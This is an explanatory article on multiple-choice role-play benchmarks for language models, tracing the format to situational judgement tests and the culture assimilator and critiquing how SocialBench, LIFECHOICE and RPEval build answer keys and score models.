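# Multiple-choice role-play tests of social and cultural competence in language models

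## What these tests are and where the format comes from

A multiple-choice role-play test measures how well a language model handles social situations while playing a character. The model reads a description of the character, a short scene and several possible replies, then picks one reply. A program compares the pick with a predetermined answer. A large set of these questions, with rules for scoring them, is called a benchmark. SocialBench is one example.

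Models that play characters are called role-playing agents. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, describe them as systems that imitate a character's traits, manner of speaking and decision preferences, with uses in games, tutoring and companionship. Researchers use the tests to compare these models on social and cultural competence. Social competence is the ability to act wisely across a wide range of social situations, which is roughly how Krumm, Lievens and colleagues define social skills in people in *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*. Cultural competence, according to *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (2024), is the ability to communicate effectively and appropriately with people of different social and cultural backgrounds. It includes knowledge of a culture and the skill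 to use that knowledge in conversation.

### An invented item and its parts

The following item is an invention and comes from no benchmark.

> Profile: You are the cook on a trading ship, with thirty years at sea. You are blunt, you never soften bad news, and you have no patience with ship's etiquette.
>
> Situation: A young sailor on his first voyage left the captain's soup in the sun, and it has spoiled. The captain has a temper, especially about food. By this ship's custom, nobody in the crew speaks for the captain, and a sailor who ruins food reports it to the mate. The sailor comes to you, frightened, and asks whether the captain will be angry.
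>
> Question: Which reply is best?
>
> A. "Yes. He'll shout, and then he'll eat biscuit. Scrub the pot."
>
> B. "He might be, but it passes. I've ruined worse. Help me start another."
>
> C. "That is for the captain to say. Go and tell the mate."
>
> D. "No, he never minds about food. Forget it and get some rest."

This whole example is one item. The profile describes the character the model plays, the situation sets the scene, and the question comes with four options. If the authors count A as correct, A is the key and B, C and D are distractors. A model earns one point for picking the key and none for picking a distractor, and its score is usually the share of items on which it picks the key. All four replies are eleven to thirteen words long, so a model can't use length to identify the key.

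A score of this kind is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. With k options and one correct answer, the chance level is 1/k, so it is 25% here and would be about 17% with six options. A model that gets 40% of four-option items right is therefore 15 percentage points above chance.

### Three standards of correctness

There is a good case for scoring A, B or C as the correct answer. This cook would say A, which is short and true but offers no comfort. A socially skilled person would more likely choose B, which admits the risk, tells the sailor that he is not the first to ruin a meal, and gives him something to do. The customs of the ship require C. There is no good case for D, which is false, as the sailor will soon find out.

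The three standards call on different parts of the item. A model needs the profile to find A but not to find B, because a kind and sensible reply would be much the same whoever was cooking. It needs the custom to find C, and the situation here states that custom. If it didn't, C would test the model's knowledge of how ships of this sort work more than its reading.

Some benchmarks use a single standard. LIFECHOICE, which Wang and colleagues describe in their review, collects decisions that characters in novels face at important moments. The model gets the scenario and the character's settings and must choose the action that fits the character's personality. Reply A follows the same standard. A model that always chose the most considerate action would do badly on any character who is not considerate.

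Many authors do not specify the standard for a correct reply. "Which reply is best?" leaves it open, whereas "Which reply would the cook give?" settles it. On a benchmark made entirely of items like this one, a model that always picked the B type of reply would score 100% under one standard and zero under either of the others. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour et al., 2026) describes a related vagueness in work on culture. Researchers use "cultural awareness", "cultural sensitivity" and "cultural competence" interchangeably, sometimes within one paper and often without a definition. This criticism concerns the names of skills rather than answer keys as such, but authors who have not defined the skill have no principled way to choose between A, B and C.

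A test can also have no key. In *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025), models played police officers in scenarios with six reasonable responses, each tied to one of six personality traits, such as conscientiousness or agreeableness. No response counts as correct, and the pattern of choices describes a tendency. This follows a distinction that *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes from the psychology of testing, between personality tests, which record typical behaviour, and cognitive tests, which record performance, where a higher score is better. The cook item doesn't fit neatly into either category when A is the key, because it treats the typical behaviour of an imaginary person as something the model can get right or wrong.

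### Situational judgement tests for people

The format is much older than language models. A situational judgement test describes a realistic situation, usually at work, and lists several courses of action. The test-taker picks one, or rates how effective each is or how likely they would be to do it. *Situational judgment tests* (Whetzel and McDaniel, 2009) gives the example of an employee who may miss a deadline that matters to the supervisor. The nine possible actions include asking for an extension, working as many hours as it takes, and quitting.

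Whetzel and McDaniel trace the idea to an American civil service examination of 1873 and to Binet's intelligence scale of 1905, both of which described situations but left people to answer in their own words. "Judgment in Social Situations", a part of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, was probably the first widely used test to list several solutions for each situation, one of them correct. Moss, who wrote the test, said in 1926 that it required "keen judgment, and a deep appreciation of human motives". In 1937 Thorndike and Stein reviewed the evidence and objected that scores on the test had very low correlations with other measures of social attributes, which raised doubt about whether picking the right social answer reflects social skill.

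Employers still adopted the format. From the 1940s, psychologists wrote such tests to identify future supervisors, and interest revived in 1990, when Motowidlo, Dunnette and Carter called them "low-fidelity simulations" of a job. In their study of managers at seven companies, test scores correlated with ratings of job performance in the .20s to .40s, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Correlations of this size are useful to an employer with many applicants, but they leave most of the variation in performance unexplained.

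It is harder to say what the scores measure. Whetzel and McDaniel argue that a situational judgement test is a method, like an interview, and not a trait, and that one test usually measures several traits at once. On average, the scores correlate at .31 with general cognitive ability. This matters for validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. A test can predict job performance quite well and still be poor evidence that a high scorer has social skill in particular, because intelligence or conscientiousness may have contributed to the score.

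Designers of these tests also have to decide whether to ask "What should one do?", which tests knowledge of the effective response, or "What would you do?", which asks people to report their own habits honestly. People may not distinguish between the two when a job or university place is at stake. For *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* (2009), researchers randomly gave 2,184 medical college candidates one instruction or the other, with the same test content. Average scores did not differ meaningfully, although the "should" scores were more closely related to cognitive ability. HumRRO, an American personnel selection research organisation, advises test writers to use "should" when the stakes are high, reasoning that candidates will answer that question anyway. However, in *Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test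 performance*, which covers 946 medical residents with little to lose and 275 applicants for residency, "would" instructions did produce lower scores after the researchers adjusted for the setting.

When people take these tests, the instruction can change from "What would you do?" to "What should one do?" without changing the scoring key. Krumm and colleagues, for instance, used both instructions in one study and each time gave a point for the response that experts judged most effective. In role-play, the two questions have different correct answers. If "you" means the cook, the answer to "What would you do?" is A, while the answer to "What should one do?" is B or C, depending on whether kindness or custom comes first.

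Krumm and colleagues mainly studied whether people need the situation at all. In their first study, from 2014, 436 students and working people took a commercial teamwork test with 35 items and four options each. About half of them saw only the options. They averaged 17.67 correct answers, against 20.64 for those who also read the situations and 8.75 for someone choosing at random. The situation made no significant difference on 25 of the 35 items after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, 19 items were easier with the situation, so the average scores are firmer evidence than the item count. They show that people could achieve most of their improvement over chance on this test without reading the situations.

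In a later think-aloud study, people who scored well without seeing the situations relied on general rules about which responses tend to work. People needed the situation more when the options described actions specific to the case. In the cook item, B would attract a reader who had seen neither the profile nor the situation, because it sounds decent. C would be much harder to justify without knowing the custom.

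### The culture assimilator

A second precursor was a workbook for teaching people about foreign customs. Fiedler, Mitchell and Triandis (1970) describe it in *The Culture Assimilator* and credit the idea to their colleague L. M. Stolurow. It was meant for people who were about to work abroad and had only two to five hours to prepare. Readers go through short incidents in which people from two cultures meet or local behaviour looks puzzling. For each incident, they pick one of four explanations and turn to a page showing whether they are right and why. After a wrong answer, they reread the incident and choose again.

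One incident began with an American student in Thailand whose teachers kept arriving late. In the finished version a Thai administrator keeps two assistants waiting for an hour. They are very angry but do not show it. He arrives, offers no apology, and all three get down to business. The reader has to choose the chief significance of this behaviour:

- the assistants were extremely good at hiding their feelings;
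- the administrator did not know that he was late;
- subordinates in Thailand must be polite to superiors whatever happens;
- the lateness meant nothing unusual to anyone present.

The third explanation is the correct answer. A reader who picks the fourth gets the feedback that the assistants were "very angry", which is unlikely if the event was insignificant. All the distractors are supposed to be plausible, and each contains some ethnocentric error, meaning that it explains the scene by the habits of the reader's own country. Fiedler and colleagues preferred to take them from explanations that Americans had given in interviews.

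To check the answer key, the developers gave the incidents and explanations, without the feedback, to a sample of people from the culture. They kept only the incidents on which a high percentage of these readers agreed. They usually collected 150 to 200 incidents and ended with 75 to 100, after about 800 hours of work over nine months.

An assimilator has the reader choose an explanation of why people acted as they did, as in the Thai incident, whereas a role-play benchmark has the reader choose what to say next, as in the cook item. An assimilator about the ship would show the cook sending the sailor to the mate and then offer four possible reasons. A reader might well pick the right reason and still not think of doing the same in the cook's place.

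The assimilator was also a means of training, so its makers had to test its effects outside the workbook. In one experiment, 16 American cadets studied the Thai version and 16 others studied geography. Each cadet then supervised pairs of students, one Thai and one from another Far Eastern country, as they put up a toy building. The leaders, the observers and the Thai students all rated the assimilator group significantly better for personal relations, but ratings of efficiency did not differ significantly. The students who were not Thai noticed little difference between the two groups of leaders, which suggests that the cadets had learned about Thailand rather than about foreigners in general. The sample was small, but the experiment examined how the cadets treated real people, which a count of correct answers does not. In 1986, Brislin, Cushner, Cherrie and Yong published a later version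 for travellers to any country. According to *Preparing Managers For Overseas Assignments*, it has 100 incidents under 18 themes.

### Why benchmark builders use multiple choice

Cost is a large part of the reason these tests use multiple choice. Krumm and colleagues also give cost as the reason most situational judgement tests for people use written scenes and ready-made answers instead of something more lifelike. The alternative for language models is to let the model speak in character, which requires a person or another model to reply. In *PersonaArena* (2026), the model under test plays the protagonist, while a second model, Qwen3-32B, plays all the other characters and runs the setting. *CuBEs* (2026), an interactive test of cultural behaviour, describes such simulation as highly token-intensive, and providers charge for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. *CuBEs*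 also needs models to judge the conversations, and those judges need checking against human opinion.

A multiple-choice item needs no second speaker or judge. The model returns a letter, and a program checks it against the answer key. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025), for example, sets its items in scenes such as food festivals and art exhibitions, and its multiple-choice and true-or-false questions all have standard reference answers. Every model gets the same items, and anyone can run them again later. Results can vary between runs because models normally choose their words partly at random, but a tester can remove most of that variation by always taking the most probable next token. The work shifts to writing the items, and models now help with that too. Yost and colleagues started from 20 scenarios by human experts and had a language model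 produce variants.

The drawbacks of this simple format are clearest in tests of culture. In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) object that multiple-choice and short-answer questions treat culture as isolated trivia and neglect its interactive side. Nejadgholi and colleagues make the point more precise by distinguishing three abilities, using the example of a user from Japan who wants help apologizing to an older colleague. Cultural awareness means having accurate information about how such apologies work. Cultural sensitivity means presenting that information respectfully and without stereotyping. Cultural competence means adapting as the conversation goes on and the user reveals more, and they argue that only multi-turn tests or studies with real users can measure it.

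Under that definition, no score from single-reply items can establish cultural competence. The looser definition in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* does not require several turns, so a carefully written item might still capture part of the skill. But because the cook gets only one reply, the item can't test what the cook would do if the sailor burst into tears at "He'll shout".

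## How one benchmark, SocialBench, was built and scored

SocialBench tests how language models behave socially when they play characters, both with one other person and in a group, in English and Chinese. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented it as the first systematic test of such behavior. They report 500 characters, over 6,000 questions and 30,800 lines of dialogue, although their counts for the separate skills add up to 7,717 questions.

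For most of the multiple-choice items, the correct answer is what the character would say, as with reply A in the cook item. But about a sixth of the questions involve no role, and more than a quarter require a written answer instead of a choice.

### Profiles and dialogues

The builders collected profiles from novels, scripts and websites such as Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, write others. To vary the profiles, they picked personality traits from a published list of 638 and sorted these into positive ("warm", "witty"), neutral ("formal") and negative ("shy", "cruel"). They then checked the profiles by hand for contradictions and false facts.

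They obtained dialogues in four ways:

- extracting scenes from novels and scripts;
- collecting real conversations between users and characters on role-play websites;
- having people talk to a general model, such as GPT-4-Turbo, while it played a character;
- having GPT-4-Turbo write both sides of a conversation.

Annotators read the dialogues and corrected lines that sounded unnatural or did not suit the speaker. These corrections matter because, in many items, a line from the dialogue is used as the correct answer. That line is the novelist's own if the scene comes from a novel, but if GPT-4-Turbo wrote the scene, it is the model's prediction of what the character would say, approved by a person. GPT-4-Turbo was also among the models tested, so it may have had an advantage on items based on dialogue it wrote. Chen and colleagues do not break down the items by origin, so readers cannot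 estimate any such advantage from the scores.

### How the builders wrote the options

The rule for writing options depends on the skill.

| Skill | Questions | Correct answer | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role style | 1,063 | The character's line from the dialogue | The same line in other tones |
| Role knowledge | 1,408 | The character's line from the dialogue | The same line with a fact changed |
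| Situational understanding | 193 | One or more answers set by experts | Other explanations of the case |
| Emotion detection | 1,016 | The label in an existing dataset | Other labels |
| Conversation memory | 2,121 | Keywords from earlier in the dialogue | None (written answer) |
| Social preference in groups | 1,916 | Behaviour that fits the character | Behaviour that contradicts the character |

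For role knowledge, annotators changed one detail of the original line, such as a time or place. They were instructed to keep the change small to make the item harder. In one example, a user asks Jay Gatsby, the hero of *The Great Gatsby*, whether he served in the war. In the answer that fits the novel, he was a lieutenant. In the distractors, he was a private, was a military doctor, or never served. Gatsby's catchphrase, "old sport", appears in the lieutenant answer and only one distractor, so a model that knew only this about him could rule out two of the four options.

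The situational items come from qualifying exams for psychological counsellors, excluding questions that needed specialist knowledge. One describes an overworked financial analyst and asks for the most fundamental cause of his problems. The answer marked correct is that he has difficulty managing stress, and one distractor is his project deadline. The model isn't given a character profile to play, so an item like this may well test social understanding, but it doesn't test role-play.

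Emotion detection items don't include a profile either. In one item, Joey from the television series *Friends* laments that his flatmate is moving out, and the model picks his mood from a list of eight. The list includes both "sadness" and "non-neutral", even though sadness is a non-neutral mood. With eight options, random guessing is right 12.5% of the time, half the rate for a four-option item. In other items in this category, the model has to find the one humorous or ironic text among several.

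In the memory questions, a user asks a character something, talks about other matters for a while and then asks again. The model writes its own reply instead of choosing an option, and a program checks the reply for keywords from the first answer. For example, a character who recommended the book *Good to Great* has to name it again.

The group items place the character in a conversation of two to ten people. The builders gave each character a positive, neutral or negative "social preference", meaning that it tends to help the group, stay out of its conflicts or cause them. To produce the wrong answer choices, they gave GPT-4-Turbo the profile, the dialogue and the expected response, and asked for three replies that did not fit the character's preferences or intentions.

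### The Pinocchio item

One of the published style items features Pinocchio, whose profile calls for naive, straightforward and childlike speech. The Blue Fairy asks whether he has been honest. He says he has, his nose grows, and he blames the wind. When she objects, he can only stammer: "Well, you see… um… I… uh…" She then asks directly whether he lied about sharing his cookies with Figaro. All four options admit it:

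- A is formal. He has "misrepresented the facts" and offers his "deepest regrets".
- B is stiff. He "didn't distribute" his cookies.
- C is plain and hesitant. It begins "Yes, I… I told a lie."
- D is slangy and cheerful. It begins "Yep, yep, I goofed up!"

The correct answer is C, the original line. The other three options restate it in different tones, so the model can't identify C by its content and is supposed to match the tone to the profile. In the cook item, by contrast, the replies differ in both tone and content.

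The Pinocchio options have at least two surface cues, features that point to the key without the intended skill. The key, C, is the only option with hesitation marks, which repeat the pattern of Pinocchio's previous line, and the only one with the word "lie", which the fairy has just used. Both cues result from how the builders wrote the options. The original line continues the conversation, so it shares words and punctuation with what came before, and a rewrite in another tone has to replace some of those words. Length is little help, because the options have between 14 and 19 words and the key has 17.

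The profile is less useful than it should be. It counts against A and B, but D is also childlike, arguably more so than C. The best reason to reject D comes from the dialogue, where the fairy has just caught Pinocchio lying, so he would probably not be cheerful. A model could therefore get this item right without the profile, while one that relied on the profile alone might choose D. The builders could have removed both cues by putting a stammer and the word "lie" in every option.

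A single item can't show how common such cues are, although the same writing rule applies to all 1,063 style items. Those items also cover far fewer characters than the benchmark's total of 500. Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, count eight characters in the English style items and eight in the Chinese ones, an average of about 66 items per character. A high score is good evidence that a model can recognise the styles of these 16 characters, but weaker evidence that it could recognise a new character's style.

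### Agreement between annotators

Three annotators independently answered each multiple-choice item. If all three agreed, the builders kept the item. If one disagreed, a fourth annotator checked it, and the builders either revised or discarded it. If two or more disagreed, the builders discarded it.

This procedure removes many items with a doubtful answer key. It can't detect surface cues, because the annotators saw the whole item and nobody recorded what they based their answers on. For example, three annotators could all choose C for the Pinocchio item because of the stammer.

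The group items caused the most disagreement. Of the 1,420 that the builders collected, 484 passed unchanged, 695 needed changes and 241 were discarded. For role style and knowledge, 2,500 of the 3,000 items in the first round passed unchanged. Neutral characters were the hardest and accounted for about 60% of the discarded group items. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report imply that roughly 19% of the neutral items passed unchanged, compared with 43% each for the positive and negative items.

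The definition of "neutral" may be partly responsible. The builders' examples of neutral behaviour include following the group's opinion, not following it, giving orders and silently observing. Two annotators who accepted this list could still disagree about what a neutral character would do next.

### Making the group options less alike

The builders also found that some group options were too similar for people to tell the key from the distractors. They compared the options by hand and, with the stated aim of reducing difficulty, replaced distractors that were very close to the key with more distinct ones. If the key was cooperative, for example, they chose a distractor that was clearly hostile or unhelpful.

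In the item about Emma, the correct answer contrasts sharply with the wrong ones. Her profile describes her as strong-willed, argumentative and opinionated. In a discussion of climate change, a man called Oliver doubts that human activity is the only cause. In the correct answer, Emma tells him that this is "not a matter of belief" and that denying it delays action. In the wrong answers she also holds humans responsible, but first concedes that there is some debate, that Oliver has a point, or that there is always room for discussion. A reader who knew nothing about Emma could find the correct answer by picking the odd one out, and a reader who knew only that she is argumentative could also find it.

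The builders had a good reason to widen the gap between the replies. When two replies are almost equally in character, which one is correct is a matter of opinion, and a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks skill. But with the wider gap, the items no longer test fine judgement. A model can score well by telling friendly replies from unfriendly ones, without being able to judge how far Emma would go or whether she would be gentler with a friend.

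For role knowledge, the builders did the opposite and kept the wrong options close to the correct one. This is safer with facts, because even a small change to the rank in Gatsby's answer makes it false. If only the tone changes slightly, the result may still be something Emma would say.

### From answers to scores

For items with one key, the score is the usual share of correct choices. Some situational items have several correct options and give partial credit. If the correct answer is A and B, the maximum is 2 points. A model that selects both gets 2, and a model that selects only A gets 1. A model that selects A and C gets 0, because any wrong selection cancels the credit for a right one. Chen and colleagues print the formula for these items as:

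> Accuracy = Σ (Scoreᵢ / MaxScoreᵢ)

Here i runs over the N questions. The formula lacks a division by N. Suppose a model earns full credit on one item, half on a second and nothing on a third. The printed formula gives 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, which can't be an accuracy. The correct version is:

> Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (Scoreᵢ / MaxScoreᵢ)

This gives 0.5, or 50%. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, since the authors average the results for these items with ordinary percentages.

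Under this kind of partial credit, a model that guesses scores higher on average by selecting fewer options. On an item with four options, two of them correct, selecting one at random earns 0.25 on average, and selecting two at random earns about 0.17. But a model that always selects one option can earn at most half the credit on such an item, however well it understands the case. A low score for situational understanding may therefore reflect how many options the model tends to select.

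For the memory questions, the score is the share of expected keywords that appear in the reply. The overall score is the unweighted average of nine category scores, with memory counted as two categories (short and long) and social preference as three. The categories differ greatly in size, so one situational item affects the overall score as much as seven role knowledge items.

### The results of 2024

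The original paper tested models that newer ones have long since replaced. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 77.25, with 93.11 on role knowledge but only 56.48 on situational understanding. In the group items, it scored 89.73 for characters with a positive social preference, 81.69 for neutral ones and 75.10 for negative ones. The highest average, 79.39, went to Xingchen-Plus, a role-play model from Alibaba, where most of the benchmark's authors worked. The weakest models scored close to chance on some skills. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 24.19 for neutral characters, where chance is 25%.

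Chen and colleagues conclude that models handled positive characters well but lacked the abilities needed for neutral and negative ones. The drop in score from 89.73 to 75.10 fits that conclusion, but it also fits a general habit of choosing pleasant replies, which would earn points for kind characters and lose them for quarrelsome ones. Another problem is that human annotators often disagreed about the correct answers for neutral characters.

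The authors also found that accuracy fell as groups grew. They say human annotators showed no such trend, but they don't report human scores. In a separate analysis of Xingchen-Plus, neutral and negative characters did best in groups that shared their preference. The authors call the decline in other groups "preference drift", meaning that the other speakers pull the character away from its intended behaviour.

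Several models built for role-play scored lower than general models from the same company. Baichuan-NPC-Turbo averaged 50.59, compared with 72.64 for the general model Baichuan-2-Turbo. Minimax-abab5.5s-chat averaged 34.58, compared with 73.87 for Minimax-abab6-chat. In the preprint of the paper, Chen and colleagues also report 62.47 for CharGLM-3 and 67.09 for GLM-3-Turbo. They attribute the gap to a bias towards in-character dialogue, which made the role-play models worse at understanding and following instructions.

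That explanation is plausible, because a model that answers the fairy as Pinocchio without naming an option could play the part well and still get no credit. But the authors do not report how often this happened, and the explanation doesn't fit every case. CharGLM-3 was level with GLM-3-Turbo on positive characters and slightly ahead on neutral ones, but far behind on negative ones (36.36 against 54.55). The instructions are the same for all three types of character, so a general failure to follow them should have lowered all three scores.

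### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Later results show that SocialBench scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Feng and colleagues retested GPT-4-Turbo and reported English and Chinese scores separately. Weighted by the number of items, their scores average about 74 for role style, 85 for role knowledge and 77 for social preference, compared with about 85, 93 and 82 in the 2024 results. The model had the same name and the items were nearly the same, so the lower scores must come largely from differences in the prompts, the settings, the model version or the way a program read the answers. Differences of a few points between models in separate papers therefore mean little.

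Feng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models play characters better if they reason step by step before answering. On SocialBench, reasoning lowered scores more often than it raised them. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 83 to 46 on English role knowledge. Feng and colleagues attribute the declines to divided attention and a drift towards formal language. It's hard to see how formal language would make a model pick the wrong letter, though it may spoil a written reply. Some models also improved sharply, with Llama-3.3-70B rising from 77 to 95 on the same items. Such large swings in both directions suggest that part of the effect comes from how the models presented their answers, not from what they knew about the characters.

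Three papers from one research group use SocialBench to test training methods on small open models. *Thinking in Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B to reason from the character's point of view. This version averaged 65.4, compared with 57.2 for ordinary training on role-play data. Its score for negative characters rose from 33.5 to 68.5, while its score for situational understanding fell slightly. *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 72.7 to 76.9 by rewarding the model during training for identifying what the character should attend to, such as an emotion or a memory.

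The newest scores are from May 2026. In *CRPO*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with separate rewards for the substance and the style of its replies. They trained it on 650 examples from another benchmark, CharacterBench, and used SocialBench only for testing. The model's average SocialBench score rose from 76.9 to 80.2. The table compares their results with those of GPT-4-Turbo from 2024, rounded to one decimal place.

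| Skill | GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | Qwen3-8B, 2026 | Qwen3-8B after CRPO training, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role knowledge | 93.1 | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| Role style | 84.6 | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| Situational understanding | 56.5 | 23.0 | 35.0 |
| Positive characters | 89.7 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Neutral characters | 81.7 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Negative characters | 75.1 | 87.0 | 85.2 |

Even before the extra training, a small open model matched or beat the 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo on every skill in the table except situational understanding. Scores on role knowledge and positive characters are already so high that better models have little room to stand out.

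Situational understanding is the exception. Five versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained by a different method, scored exactly 28.0 on it, while Qwen2.5-7B-RoleMRC, a role-play model with a lower overall average than Qwen3-8B, scored 68.3. This pattern is hard to explain by social understanding alone. Given how these items are scored, it could arise if each model tends to select a fixed number of options, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

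Role-play models still tend to score lower than general ones. CoSER-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on conversations between established fictional characters, averages 57.1 on SocialBench, almost 20 points below Qwen3-8B, which has no role-play training. On CharacterBench, where models write their own replies, Tang and colleagues report nearly equal averages of 3.67 and 3.70. This supports the 2024 explanation that role-play training can damage a model's ability to answer test questions more than its ability to play a part. However, the two models are built on different base models, so role-play training may not account for the whole gap.

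CoSER's score for negative characters is only 15.9, well below the 25% expected from guessing. This might be because it sometimes failed to name an option. If it always named one, it chose the distractors more often than chance, and for these characters the distractors are mostly the more agreeable replies.

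## How the correct answer is decided

A score below chance, like CoSER's on negative characters, is evidence about a model only if the answer key is right. Benchmark builders can take the key from a source text, ask experts, count votes, or write the scenario so that a rule determines the correct answer. A few benchmarks have no answer key. The meaning of a high score and the mistakes to look for both depend on this choice.

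### Keys from a source text

SocialBench's style and knowledge items use a character's own line as the key. LIFECHOICE, a collection of 1,462 decisions from 388 novels, uses what the character does in the book. Xu, Wang and colleagues describe in *Character is Destiny* (2024) how they built it from a website where literary experts summarise and analyse novels. GPT-4 read this material, picked out important decisions and the reasons for them, and wrote a question with four options for each. The distractors are meant to be plausible for somebody else in the same position. Ten students then removed items they thought poor.

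One item comes from *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean, who has become a respected mayor under a new identity, learns that a court is about to convict an innocent man who looks like him. He can keep silent, persuade the man to run away, reveal the truth in court, or look for a legal loophole that might save them both. In the novel he reveals the truth, so that is clearly the correct answer. But a model that always chose the noblest option would also get this item right, without knowing anything about Valjean. It would get the item about Michael Corleone in *The Godfather* wrong, because he attacks his family's enemies when he could have asked the government for help.

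A high score here means the model can predict what the novelist wrote, which is not always what the character's personality implies. Xu and colleagues concede that a plot can force a character into an illogical choice. They also tested 40 characters with different amounts of the preceding story. When GPT-4 had only the early part, its accuracy was close to the 25% chance level for most characters, and it rose as the model read more. For decisions caused by outside events, accuracy sometimes changed abruptly. In such cases, a description of the character's personality may not be enough to determine the correct answer.

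In a small test, three students answered questions about six novels they had never heard of. They were right 92.01% of the time when they had the full text up to the decision, and 66.82% when they had only a character description and some retrieved passages. GPT-4 scored 63.05% on the same material. Missing information, rather than worse judgement, might therefore account for about 25 of the 29 points between GPT-4's score and the students' full-text score. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact figures, but the difference between the students' two scores is large.

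An answer taken from a source text can also be correct without being the only correct option, because a novelist chooses one of many replies that would suit the character. The ship's cook might say "He'll shout" on one page and only grunt on another. If both replies were among the options, the one the novelist used in that scene would be no more in character than the other.

### Expert keys

Developers of situational judgement tests for people usually ask experts to decide the correct answers. The developers of the MSCEIT, an emotional intelligence test, have changed their minds about this more than once. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) recount in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* that they first argued for general consensus, where the right answer is whatever most people choose. Critics objected that this might fail to identify people who are unusually good at understanding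 emotions. For example, someone who reads a face correctly loses points if most people misread it.

They then recommended scoring by expert consensus, so a test-taker who chose the same answer as 81% of the experts received 0.81 points. For the new version, eight psychologists scored every option using manuals that summarised the research, then discussed their disagreements. The panel discarded six of the 159 items. Mayer and colleagues call this "veridical scoring" because it bases the answers on research findings as well as the experts' own opinions.

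Expert judgment suits questions that psychologists have researched, such as how a person's feelings might change after an event. It's less useful for role-play, because there is no research on what the ship's cook would say, and an expert has only the profile to go on, like everyone else. Experts could still judge which reply would calm a frightened sailor, but that would identify reply B, the socially skilled answer, rather than reply A, the one the cook would give.

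Even in a real profession, researchers disagree about which experts should decide the correct answer. Beesley, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Situational judgement tests*, questioned who knows the right order when a medical test asks candidates to rank several responses. They suspected that the items separated candidates mainly by how they ranked the mediocre and poor responses, which has doubtful clinical relevance, and they proposed asking for the single best answer instead. After other researchers replied about the choice of experts, Beesley and colleagues reanalysed their data using only the 49 senior doctors who worked closely with newly qualified ones.

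According to *The Role of Expertise in Scoring Situational Judgment Tests*, answer keys from highly experienced experts predict job performance better than keys from ordinary job holders or crowdsourced novices. Researchers can make that comparison because they can measure how well employees go on to do their jobs. They can't check the key for an invented character this way, because the character has no later job performance to measure.

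Test builders can also derive the answer key from a theory. *Measuring Teachers' Social-Emotional Competence* describes a test that uses theories of emotion regulation and classroom interaction to classify teachers' reactions, so readers can see why a response counts as effective. A high score then means that the answers agree with the theory. Mayer and colleagues object to relying on a single theory, because not everyone will accept it and it may not fit the evidence perfectly.

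### Majority vote in RPEval

Counting votes is cheaper than assembling experts, and if people make different mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group. Most of the answer keys in RPEval come from votes, but the groups are small.

El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues built the benchmark described in *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) as part of a project on teaching soft skills for customer service. When they asked a language model to invent characters, it kept producing the same ones, so they wrote a program to generate attributes such as age, race, likes and personality traits, and had GPT-4o turn these into 3,125 character descriptions. GPT-4o also wrote 18,850 scenarios in which another character speaks to the one the model is playing.

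Throughout February 2025, visitors to a website received a random character and scenario and answered as that character would. They picked an emotion from a menu, or answered yes or no in scenarios about decisions and morals. The site had no login, so nobody knows how many people took part. El Boudouri and colleagues advertised it on forums about artificial intelligence and role-playing, whose members may not answer as the general public would.

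The site collected 48,687 responses, an average of 5.32 per scenario. The builders dropped scenarios with fewer than three responses. They kept a yes/no item if more than 70% of voters agreed, and an emotion item if one emotion received more than 55% of votes. The final benchmark has 6,079 yes/no items, 2,698 emotion items and 241 items on staying in character, which needed no votes.

The number of scenarios that failed the vote is unclear. An average of 5.32 votes per scenario implies that about 9,150 scenarios received votes, and 8,777 of the scenarios that needed votes are in the final set. By those figures, only about 4% failed, which would be unusually high agreement among anonymous voters. El Boudouri and colleagues do not explain what happened to the rest of the 18,850.

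In one published item, both answers to a yes/no question are reasonable. Almhil, a Moon Elf, learned to be a smith, then trained as a warrior, and became an adventurer to avoid punishment for an unnamed offence. Another character tells Almhil that the Royal Armory needs smiths to make enchanted weapons, describes this as a chance to become a legend, and asks, "What do you say?" The keyed answer is "yes", which fits Almhil's longing to become a legend, but a fugitive might prefer not to work for the crown.

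### How a split vote passes the threshold

A 70% threshold isn't strict when there are so few votes. Suppose people are evenly split on an item, so each voter is equally likely to say "yes" or "no".

With three votes, all three must agree, because two out of three is only 67%. If every sequence of "yes" and "no" votes is equally likely, this happens in 2 of 8 sequences, so the item passes with probability 25%. With four votes, at least three must agree, which happens in 10 of 16 sequences, or 62.5%. With five votes, at least four must agree, which happens in 12 of 32 sequences, or 37.5%.

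In general, if n people vote and m is the smallest whole number above 0.7n, the probability is:

> P(pass) = 2 × [C(n, m) + C(n, m+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

| Votes | Votes that must agree | Chance that an evenly split item passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 5 | 21.9% |
| 7 | 5 | 45.3% |
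| 8 | 6 | 28.9% |
| 20 | 15 | 4.1% |

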